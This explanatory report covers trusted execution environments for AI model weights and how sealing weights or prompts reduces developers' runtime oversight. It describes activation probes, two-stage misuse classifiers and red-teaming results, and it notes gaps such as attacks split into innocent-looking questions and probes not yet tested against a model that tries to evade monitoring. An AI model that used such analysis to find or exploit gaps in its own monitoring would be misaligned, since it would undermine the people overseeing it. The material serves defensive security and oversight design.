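# Weight Confidentiality and Runtime Oversight of AI Models

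## Running a model inside a trusted execution environment

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Weight confidentiality means keeping them from everyone without permission to hold them, including the people who operate the computers the model runs on. Runtime oversight means monitoring a deployed model's inputs, outputs, internal states or use of resources to catch misuse, faults or unsafe behaviour. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's own operator cannot read, affects both goals. It lets a developer run a model on somebody else's machine without handing over the weights, but the same isolation can shut out people with good reasons to look inside, such as safety teams, incident investigators,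 outside auditors and regulators.

### Why developers guard weights

The research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights deserve protection ahead of training data or source code because they condense everything that went into the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids that expense, and only has to learn the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal, and pay for inference, the work of running a trained model to get answers. RAND priced this at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most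 capable models of the time had already leaked.

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a processor must decrypt them to compute an answer. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are very slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a confidential chatbot service, cites one that produces about 0.2 tokens per second. On an unprotected server, weights and prompts therefore stay unencrypted in memory while the model runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that this exposes them to the host operating system, to anyone with physical access, and to the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones.

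RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs. Level 2 covers professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Level 5 covers the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

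RAND introduced confidential computing, which means running workloads in TEEs, at level 4 and set conditions for its use. The TEE must resist physical attack, which the GPU versions of 2024 did not. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and hold the only copy. It may run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed, and this code may only decrypt the weights, run inference and output the model's response. At level 5, the weights would be stored only inside a sealed device modelled on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant boxes that hold an organisation's most sensitive keys. The device would allow inference and limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), with both hardware and signed code enforcing the limits. RAND knew of no such device and judged level 5 unattainable at the time.

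These levels reflect expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some interviewees thought level 3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step to take, though RAND called the technology "nascent" in mid-2024.

### What the hardware provides

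Early TEEs protected a single program. Intel's version, SGX, offered roughly one gigabyte of protected memory, far too little for a large language model. Current systems mostly use a confidential virtual machine, which protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never have, so an operator who dumps the memory gets ciphertext. The hardware also detects attempts to alter or replay that memory.

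Remote attestation lets a distant party check what is running inside the TEE. In a step called measurement, the hardware computes cryptographic hashes of the software and settings loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. The hardware then signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and anyone who receives the signed statement can compare the hashes with the ones they expected.

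The trusted computing base is the set of hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For a confidential virtual machine, it includes the processor and its firmware, the operating system inside the virtual machine, and every library that the inference program loads. It excludes the host operating system and usually the hypervisor. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, however, the hypervisor issues the attestation document, so customers must still trust it. Protecting a whole virtual machine lets existing software run with little change, but the extra software gives an attacker more code to target than a single small program would.

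### Three parties and two aims

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is the fullest public account of how to run a language model with these protections. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, also co-wrote the RAND report, so the two documents share some of their outlook.

The design involves three parties. The model owner, usually the developer, holds the rights to the weights. The data owner is the user who supplies prompts and receives answers. The service provider runs the machines. In the threat model, each party treats the other two as adversaries. One option for models with dangerous capabilities is to seal the weights from the start of training so that even the model owner's staff cannot read them.

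Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two aims that people often confuse. A confidential model keeps its weights and architecture hidden from the provider, or from a customer who runs the model in its own data centre. Confidential data means that only the user and the model can see the prompts and answers. A system can pursue either aim without the other. A provider that decrypts each prompt on arrival and passes it to a confidential model can read the prompts but not the weights. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model on patient records needs to keep the data confidential but has no secret weights to protect.

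### One launch from start to finish

In the reference design, a model whose weights sit encrypted in storage comes to life as follows.

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and places the result in ordinary cloud storage. A key management service, a system that guards keys and performs operations with them on request, holds a second key. That second key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key.
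2. The provider's loader program starts the TEE. The machine hashes the low-level boot code, the operating system and the inference program and records the results. This is called measured boot.
3. The program inside the TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one private and one public, and requests an attestation document. The document carries the measurements and the fresh public key, under the hardware's signature.
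4. The program sends the document to the key service, together with the wrapped data key. The service verifies the signature and checks that the measurements belong to software the model owner has approved.
5. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the fresh public key and sends it back. Only the TEE that holds the private half can open it. This is key release.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the boundary and loads the model.

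The security of the weights depends on where the key service runs. Renting it from the cloud provider is easiest, but the provider then operates the service, and anyone who can edit its access rules can obtain the weights. A model owner can instead run the service on its own machine, but must then build it securely and validate attestation documents correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's top two levels effectively require this, though they concede that it is awkward because some TEEs have no persistent storage for a key. The launch described above uses an outside key service, so it falls short of level 4.

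*OpenPcc* implements private requests to a running model on an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The user's software first obtains a signed attestation of the machine. It checks the signature, the reported state of the hardware and software (including that debugging is off), and that the signed statement commits to the machine's public key. Without the last check, an attacker between the user and the machine could forward a genuine attestation with a different public key and read everything that followed. The user's software then encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machine can decrypt it, and a gateway forwards the encrypted prompt. The machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer, then erases the prompt and intermediate results before sending the answer. Collecting a new attestation takes about two seconds, but one attestation serves many requests.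 The user's checks take about 1.5 milliseconds.

A matching measurement identifies the code but doesn't show whether it behaves well. Someone has to read the source and confirm that the program in the TEE was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic favour reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same source independently and compares the results bit by bit. They can publish the program because it is a generic loader with no built-in secrets; it receives them later in encrypted form.

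### From the processor to the GPU

A TEE that covers only the main processor is of little use for large models. In *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, Dong and Wang (2025) ran a model with 14 billion weights in an Intel TDX virtual machine without a GPU and got 3.4 tokens per second, compared with 69 on an unprotected machine with a GPU.

Extending the boundary to the GPU requires protecting the data it exchanges with the processor, because the operator can reach the connection between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes two methods. In the first, the confidential virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in shared memory called a bounce buffer. Anyone on the host can read this buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The GPU copies the data out and decrypts it in its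 own protected memory. The second method encrypts the direct link between the chips, which removes the need for a bounce buffer but requires support from both the processor and the GPU. The setup that Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 still used bounce buffers.

The GPU's identity also needs to be verified. NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each chip at manufacture and never exposes it to software. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, a verification service must check the GPU's signed report and the processor's measurements before the model's decryption key can enter the virtual machine.

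This protection is no longer limited to one GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treated the accelerator as a single device in their 2025 design and left out the links between GPUs. NVIDIA had meanwhile introduced Protected PCIe, a mode for eight-GPU systems of its Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, supports up to eight GPUs and encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between them. According to VentureBeat, the generation after that, Rubin, extends the encryption to a full rack of 72 GPUs.

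Eight GPUs may still be too few for the largest models. A Blackwell B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight hold just under 1.5 terabytes, and RAND was already estimating the size of frontier weights in terabytes in 2024. Confidential computing also makes it harder to spread a model over several machines, because it stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually do. Asad and Grunseid note this problem but did not measure its effect.

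What they did measure, on a single host with eight B200s, was the slowdown from switching the protection on and changing nothing else. They traced it to two causes. The first is that every job the processor hands to the GPU now travels through an encrypted command channel, which raises the cost of one submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The added time per generation step is then roughly

added time = number of submissions × 12 microseconds.

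vLLM, a widely used serving program, made about 185 submissions per step. That added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51, and throughput fell by a third. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as one job removes nearly all of this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the protected run's time from 2.41 to 1.04 times that of the unprotected run. The second cause of the slowdown is the encryption of traffic between GPUs, which reduces bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent. No software change can recover that bandwidth, but the effect on throughput depends on the workload. With eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and by about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens, because most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt.

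| Measured by | Hardware | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 8-billion-weight model, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 72-billion-weight model, patched serving software | under 1% in most runs |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 and 8 B200s | 229-billion-weight model, long answers | 1.5% and about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | training | 10–13%, and 24% in one run with 8-bit numbers |
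| NVIDIA | B300 system | 397-billion-weight model | 1.0–7.5% |
| *OpenPcc* | 1 H100 | 8-billion-weight model | 3.8% (median, token generation) |

NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, advertises that protected models run at 98 per cent of their unprotected speed, a figure from the favourable end of its own results. But three separate measurements put the slowdown for well-tuned inference below 10 per cent, so speed is no longer a strong reason to leave a deployed model unprotected. Teams that run unpatched standard software may see a much larger slowdown.

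NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) from the GPU's protection. By that description, the GPU's protection alone does not meet RAND's first requirement for level 4, so a data centre has to add guards, locked rooms and other layers of protection. The operator can also still switch the machine off.

### What the seal rules out

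A trusted execution environment (TEE) affects oversight because it disables the tools engineers normally use to see what a program is doing. Breakpoints, execution traces and performance counters all stop working from outside, since each could reveal protected memory or leak hints about it. The same applies to GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that under confidential computing, NVIDIA's profiling tool still started but shut off its own GPU tracing, and the standard GPU timer could return negative durations. NVIDIA restricts both on purpose. They had to put the GPU into debug mode to see where the time went, and they advise anyone running such a system to plan on observing it through CPU-side profiling and overall throughput.

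Operators cannot safely use debug mode on a live model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE as well. *OpenPcc* goes further and removes remote login, the command shell and administrator accounts from the protected machine, so that even its own operators cannot access it.

The other feature is a rule limiting what the program may do with the weights and prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow only what is "absolutely required for inference". Users should be able to verify that nobody saves, copies or logs their data in a way that allows later access. RAND's rule for level 4 is stricter about what may leave the environment. It prohibits releasing weights, keys, or any information that the model did not itself output. Read literally, that forbids even a one-line alert that a prompt looked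 dangerous.

Yet from level 3 upwards, RAND also calls for automated and manual monitoring of queries, with malicious ones blocked. Level 4 adds a separate component, possibly another AI model, that inspects outputs. RAND also notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) needs full access to the weights, so it can't work through any of the restricted interfaces RAND would permit. A level 4 operator therefore has to both seal the model and monitor it. If the monitor is to run inside the boundary, its code must be in the audited program before launch, because any later addition changes the measurement, and the key service then withholds the key.

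## Who cannot see what in four kinds of deployment

A developer needs a monitor inside the protected machine only when nobody responsible for oversight can read the traffic outside it. Published designs and products fall into roughly four arrangements, which differ mainly in who holds the weights and who can read the prompts and answers.

A party needs both the weights and the text of a conversation to closely reconstruct the model's internal states, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. A party that has both can do this by running the text through another copy of the model.

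### Weights hidden from a rented cloud

In the mildest case, a developer rents GPUs from a cloud company and wants to stop that company from copying the model. The weights are readable only inside the TEE and on the developer's own machines. Users send prompts to a gateway, a server that decrypts each request, passes it to the TEE and returns the answer.

Whoever runs the gateway can read the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two kinds of service a cloud company can sell. It can rent out virtual machines and accelerators, on which the model owner builds its own service, including the gateway, or it can sell inference as a finished service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google does with Vertex AI. In their example, when the provider decrypts the prompts, the model owner never sees them. So a developer that wants to hide its weights and keep monitoring its users has to run the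 gateway itself. If it runs the gateway on the cloud's ordinary machines, the cloud company can read the prompts too.

A developer with its own gateway loses little oversight. It can screen prompts before they reach the model, screen the answers, keep logs and compare requests across accounts. It can't attach debugging tools to the live TEE, but it can rerun a logged conversation on an unprotected machine with every tool attached. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not discuss monitoring in these terms, but this follows from their design. The main loss is that faults that occur only on the live machine, such as a bug in the confidential serving software, are harder to diagnose, because a rerun elsewhere may not reproduce them.

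Hiding the weights from a cloud company would also leave a developer free to keep its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had imposed a 30-day retention policy on business customers who wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A TEE around the weights is compatible with such a policy as long as the prompts pass through Anthropic first.

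### A model on the customer's own machines

A bank or hospital may want to run a proprietary model in its own data centre to keep its records on site. The model owner then has to protect the weights from the customer, while the customer has to protect its data from the model owner. In NVIDIA's description of such a deployment, the model owner supplies the encrypted weights and the contents of the virtual machine that will run them, and decides which measured software may receive the decryption key. The customer decides who may use the model, what data goes in, where the answers go, what the logs contain and how long they are kept.

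NVIDIA also says that the customer gets no access to unencrypted weights, keys or the model's internals, and that the model owner gets no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs. The two sides agree on signed software, permitted network paths, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key. They don't normally need to read all of each other's source code, though NVIDIA says that code that handles customer data may still need a source review or an outside audit.

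The model owner can therefore see very little. It can tell when a copy of the model starts, because the key service records each key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of that service and, for especially risky models, suggest keeping it offline until a launch needs it. The owner can also refuse the key the next time a customer starts the model. But the release record doesn't show what the customer asked, so the owner would need some other reason to suspect misuse.

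The TEE also does not hide the customer's prompts from the model owner's software, which runs inside it and handles them in readable form. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider. The customer is protected by its control of the network, since the software can send data out only along paths the customer allows. The model owner therefore needs the customer's agreement to oversee the model with a monitor that reports back to it.

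### Prompts hidden from the model owner

In the third arrangement, the model owner runs the service but cannot read what passes through it. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, offers this as the encrypted version of Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the encrypted version went live on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge.

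Cohere's *Security Model* describes much the same request path as *OpenPcc*, with keys that never leave the attested machine. The cloud company, the load balancer and Cohere's own staff see only ciphertext. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists the information that must stay visible for the service to work: the model's name, the time and size of the traffic, and operating figures such as latency and utilisation. Cohere can still stop or restart the machine, so it keeps a means of enforcement that a model owner lacks when the customer owns the hardware.

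Cohere offers no way to bypass the TEE for debugging or support. It says that if someone tried to compel it to hand over a customer's conversations, it would have no readable text to produce, because the keys stay inside the TEE and nothing is kept after each request is processed. An investigator with a court order would have to go to the customer. Kerner reports that Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it doesn't log, export or leak data. Such an audit would reassure customers, but it would also confirm that Cohere has no records for a misuse investigator to examine.

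OpenAI is testing a similar service called Private Inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware, and in theory OpenAI's engineers cannot read them while a query runs. The product is in alpha, and OpenAI is still adding confidential computing capacity and has given no date for general release. OpenAI pairs the service with Private Safety Processing, which its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes as an automated system that sends the company a limited safety signal without the customer's content. Cohere's *Security Model* mentions no equivalent.

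Without such a system, the model owner loses most of its usual evidence. Its staff cannot read a suspicious conversation, search old ones for a pattern or rerun one to find out why the model behaved that way. The owner still has the weights, but it needs the customer's cooperation to investigate because only the customer has the text.

### Weights sealed from their owner

For models dangerous enough to need RAND's top two security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two ways to prevent even the owner from seeing the weights. The developer can train the model on heavily secured but otherwise ordinary servers, encrypt the finished weights for use inside a TEE, and destroy every unencrypted copy. Or it can do all the training inside a TEE, so that no unencrypted copy exists outside one. Their paper does not cover the design of the second method, which would be hard to build at the scale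 of frontier training. Asad and Grunseid measured protected training on only a single machine.

Sealing a model's weights does not determine who can read the prompts. The owner can still run the gateway, log every conversation and block users, but it can no longer rerun a conversation on an unsealed copy of the model, because none exists. To find out why the model gave a dangerous answer, staff can ask it more questions through the permitted interface, but they can inspect its internals only with tools built into the sealed program beforehand.

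Safety researchers can study the weights of a model trained on ordinary servers until the developer destroys the last unencrypted copy, but training inside a TEE never gives them that chance. Keeping an unencrypted copy for research would solve this problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a copy may be easier to steal than the sealed one.

The table compares the four arrangements, assuming that the TEE contains no monitoring software. For the first and last rows, it also assumes that the model owner runs the gateway on machines the cloud company cannot read.

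| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can read prompts and answers | Who can study internal states | Who sees metadata | Oversight lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden from a rented cloud | Model owner | User and model owner | Model owner, by rerunning a logged conversation | Model owner; cloud company sees traffic and load | Debugging of the live machine |
| Model on the customer's machines | Model owner, on its own copy | Customer | Nobody, unless owner and customer cooperate | Customer; model owner learns only of key releases | Owner's misuse detection, logs and incident investigation |
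| Prompts hidden from the model owner | Model owner | Customer | Nobody, unless owner and customer cooperate | Model owner and cloud company see model name, timing, size and load | Owner's review of conversations, logs and incident investigation |
| Weights sealed from their owner | Nobody | User and model owner | Nobody | Model owner; cloud company sees traffic and load | Interpretability research, debugging, and examination of the model after an incident |

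### One harmful request

Suppose an employee of a business customer asks the model to help break into a water company's control system, and the model complies. It might have refused in any of the four arrangements, because its refusal training is part of the weights and works just as well inside a TEE.

If a developer has hidden its weights only from a rented cloud, the request reaches the developer's gateway in readable form. Automated filters there can block the request or the answer on its way back. If both filters miss it, staff can still find the conversation in the log later, look for related ones and close the account. The cloud company can't distinguish this encrypted request from any other.

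When the employer runs the model in its own data centre, only the employer could notice the request. Its security team may catch it if the employer logs prompts and someone checks them. The model owner learns nothing unless the employer reports the request. If the employer itself is behind the request, everyone who can see it has a reason to keep quiet.

With Cohere's service, Cohere would see which model somebody used, when they used it, and how many bytes they sent. The employer could again notice, if it records what its staff send before their software encrypts it. OpenAI's pilot could also produce an automated alert.

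When the weights are sealed from their owner but the prompts are not, the owner can detect a harmful request as easily as in the rented-cloud case. However, finding out whether the model failed to recognise the request as harmful, or recognised it and helped anyway, may require inspecting the model's internal states. Nobody can do that unless the sealed program already includes a way to inspect them.

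Hiding the weights from others barely affects a model owner's own monitoring. The owner loses far more of that ability when it cannot read the prompts, either because users encrypt them so that its gateway cannot read them or because the customer runs the machines. Sealing the weights from the owner leaves misuse detection mostly intact but damages research into the model.

Some people at the companies dispute how much private prompts reduce oversight. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from OpenAI, Tetali rejects the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into user data, and argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards. That is plausible for a filter that judges one request at a time, since it can run where no person can read the prompt. But OpenAI acknowledges that harmful intent often becomes clear only when several interactions are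 viewed together. Its existing checks for customers whose data it does not retain assess each interaction separately, so an employee who split the attack on the water company into twenty innocent-looking questions might get past all of them.

### Whether sealed weights bring private prompts with them

If hiding weights does little harm to oversight and hiding prompts does a lot, it matters whether a developer can hide the weights alone. The two will arguably tend to arrive together, because a processor needs both the weights and the prompt unencrypted in the same place to compute an answer. A TEE that hides the weights from the machine's operator therefore already hides the prompt during the computation. To hide the prompt from everyone else, the developer only has to let users encrypt it with a key that belongs to the TEE instead of the gateway. *OpenPcc* already works this way. Red Hat's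 *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) markets TEEs as one solution that protects both a customer's data and a proprietary model.

Protecting a model's weights does not automatically protect users' prompts, or vice versa. In the rented-cloud arrangement, the TEE hides the weights, but the model owner still reads every prompt because prompts pass through its gateway first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights and prompts travel by different routes and need separate designs. According to Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview*, the company's encrypted service keeps prompts private even when it runs open models such as Gemma and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. When weights and prompts share a boundary, adding the second protection takes little extra work, but a developer still has to decide to add it.

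The products on sale also give no evidence that private prompts and sealed weights arrive together. Cohere and OpenAI both advertise the privacy of prompts, but neither promises to seal the weights in its public descriptions of its services. The pressure for privacy seems to come from customers who don't want their supplier to read their data. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data retention policy. Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work.

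Some people in AI security expect private AI clouds, hosted services whose own provider cannot read the traffic, to become the default way of using AI within a few years. Apple already runs one, Private Cloud Compute, for requests too demanding for its phones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 makes a narrower prediction in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), that hesitant business customers may soon require this kind of protection rather than treat it as a selling point. The business forecast looks safer, since Cohere charges nothing extra for encryption and Anthropic announced a scheme in September 2026 that stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys. Consumer services have a stronger reason to hold back. Faisal notes that OpenAI trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and it could not keep doing this in the same way if it couldn't read them.

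## Activation probes and debugging inside a protected machine

Activation probes and debuggers need access to the model while it runs, unlike filters that screen only the text of prompts and answers. A probe checks the model's internal states for signs of misuse, and a debugger lets an engineer stop a faulty program and examine its memory. Inside a protected machine, probes are harder to run and maintain, and ordinary debugging is impossible.

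### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, for every token. In Beam, a model with 501 billion weights from the developer Reflection AI, each list has 5,120 entries. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest version uses one layer and computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

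The a's are the activations for one token. The w's and b are fixed numbers that the developer finds by training the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users.

The probe runs alongside the model, scoring each token of the prompt as the model processes it and then each token of the answer as the model produces it. The serving software can therefore stop a harmful answer before it is complete, or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check.

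Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), earlier work at Anthropic, found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the model they guarded.

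### Results from production models

Google now uses probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them, which looked only at prompts. The main difficulty was long prompts. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt works tolerably on short text, but in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, the harmless tokens outweigh a short harmful request. The chosen design computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier.

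| Test prompts | Error counted | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
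| Attacks that another model disguised as stories | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model and roughly matches it on simple attacks, but it misses about twice as many of the devious ones. These results come from test sets, which may not resemble live traffic. Kramár and colleagues got the best value from a combination in which the probe decides the clear cases and Gemini decides the doubtful ones. One such combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

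Anthropic's system also has two stages. A probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that a user is extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a specially trained version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the text, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means recording decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 per cent. The system used 3.5 per cent of the computing power of Anthropic's previous safeguards.

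Red-teamers, people hired to break the system, then made about 198,000 attempts in about 1,700 hours of work. They found one serious weakness, and no single technique extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions. The two stages work well together partly because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. The shadow deployment is weaker evidence of accuracy than the red-teaming, because a refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were correct or how much misuse got through.

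*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026), from Reflection AI, gives the most detailed figures on the overhead of running a probe. The team built a probe for Beam with about 350,000 weights. It carries a small memory from token to token, so each score also reflects earlier parts of the conversation. They trained it on about a million labelled passages, each covering a single request, action or explanation, so that it would learn where in a conversation the harm occurs.

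At the more sensitive setting, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages and raised a false alarm in 5.4 per cent of harmless conversations. At the stricter setting, it caught 65 per cent and raised a false alarm in about 1 per cent. Many of these harmless conversations were deliberately difficult, and in a separate set of ordinary coding sessions the sensitive setting flagged 0.56 per cent. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the same passages as text, caught 72.7 per cent at a comparable setting. The text classifiers did better on isolated requests when Alfano and colleagues allowed few false alarms, so the probe's advantage may be limited to long agent sessions like those they trained it on.

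If the aim is to interrupt an attack, timing matters as much as accuracy. The probe flagged 28 per cent of harmful conversations only after the first harmful passage, and it never flagged another 6 per cent. The team also replayed recorded attacks that had beaten Beam's existing safeguards, and the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But the attackers had never faced the probe, so they couldn't adapt to it. The team also hasn't tested the probe against a model that tries to evade monitoring.

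When the probe shared a GPU with the model, it cut output by 4.8 per cent with 64 simultaneous users and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on an extra GPU of its own reduced the loss of output to 0.6 per cent.

Companies also run probes on the AI systems their own staff use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of AI reviewers and human responders.

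### Where the probe has to run

A probe needs unencrypted activations, which in a protected deployment exist only inside the TEE. Sending them to an outside monitoring server would remove that protection. The activations entering a model's first layer are vectors that stand for individual tokens, so exporting them is nearly the same as exporting the prompt. Deeper layers mix in information from earlier text, which makes it harder to say how much of the exact wording an outsider could recover. But their activations still reflect what the conversation is about, since a probe could not work otherwise. A provider that promises private prompts should therefore treat activations like prompts. Activations also take up more than a thousand times as much space as the text, about 10 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number for the single layer that Reflection's probe uses.

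The probe fits easily inside the boundary. If it runs on its own GPU, that GPU must also be inside, and it takes up one of the eight that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation can protect together. Confidential computing might also slow the probe. None of the three teams reports a test inside a TEE, but Asad and Grunseid's measurements suggest that the slowdown would be small. One extra job per generation step would add about 12 microseconds, lengthening the step by about 0.3 per cent.

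The second stage is harder to fit inside the protected machine. Google and Anthropic both use another language model to read the text of doubtful cases. If that model ran outside the boundary, then at Anthropic's escalation rate, about 110 exchanges would be exposed for every one the system refused. To keep those exchanges private, a developer would have to run the second model inside as well, where its weights take up protected memory. Reflection's results might encourage a developer to rely on a stronger probe alone instead, but it would then have to accept more false alarms or more misses.

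Reflection's probe detects one kind of misuse in one model, so the company has to retrain it whenever Beam's weights change substantially, and will want to do so when attackers find a way past it. If the probe is part of the sealed program, each new version changes the program's measurement. Someone then has to review the program, add the new measurement to the key service's approved list and restart the machine. The old measurement must also come off the list, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could exploit a retired program with a known flaw if the key service still accepts it.

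A developer could avoid the rebuild by loading the probe after launch as encrypted data, just as it loads the model's weights. The program's measurement would then no longer identify the probe, so customers would need another way to check which one was running. That check matters because a developer could train the same small network to flag trade secrets or political opinions.

Training a probe also requires activations. Alfano and colleagues obtained theirs by running about 2.1 billion tokens of recorded conversations through a copy of Beam. A developer that keeps a readable copy of the weights can do this on ordinary servers, even if it seals the deployed copy. A developer that seals the weights even from itself must either train its probes before destroying the last readable copy or build the training software into the TEE.

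After an incident like the attack on the water company, probe scores could also help investigators work out whether the model recognised the request as harmful. In Reflection's replay of successful attacks, most flags came before Beam had begun its answer, so its activations already contained the information that the request was harmful, and Beam complied anyway. This doesn't prove that Beam recognised the harm, because a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's response. Researchers would normally test this by altering the activations and observing how the answer changes, but a fixed probe inside a sealed program can't do that.

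### Why sealed machines exclude debuggers

A debugger can expose protected memory and can also change a program while it runs. Remote attestation measures software at launch, so the signed measurement no longer describes the program once an engineer has altered it. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, argue that this conflict is unavoidable in a single undivided TEE, because nobody can measure in advance the commands that a person will type.

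Common software for confidential computing follows the same logic. In production, Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running packaged applications in TEEs, disables the command engineers normally use to open a session inside a running application. When a program crashes, engineers can't attach a debugger or examine a copy of its memory. Bing and colleagues cite a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that unrestricted debugging makes it "almost impossible" to protect the workload.

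Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows how a large service can operate under such a rule. It runs on Apple's own server chips instead of in a confidential virtual machine. Apple said in 2024 that the servers have no remote shell and no privileged interface that would let its engineers bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. The servers also have no general-purpose logging, and only structured logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave them. Outside researchers can run and debug the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac, with demonstration models instead of the real service.

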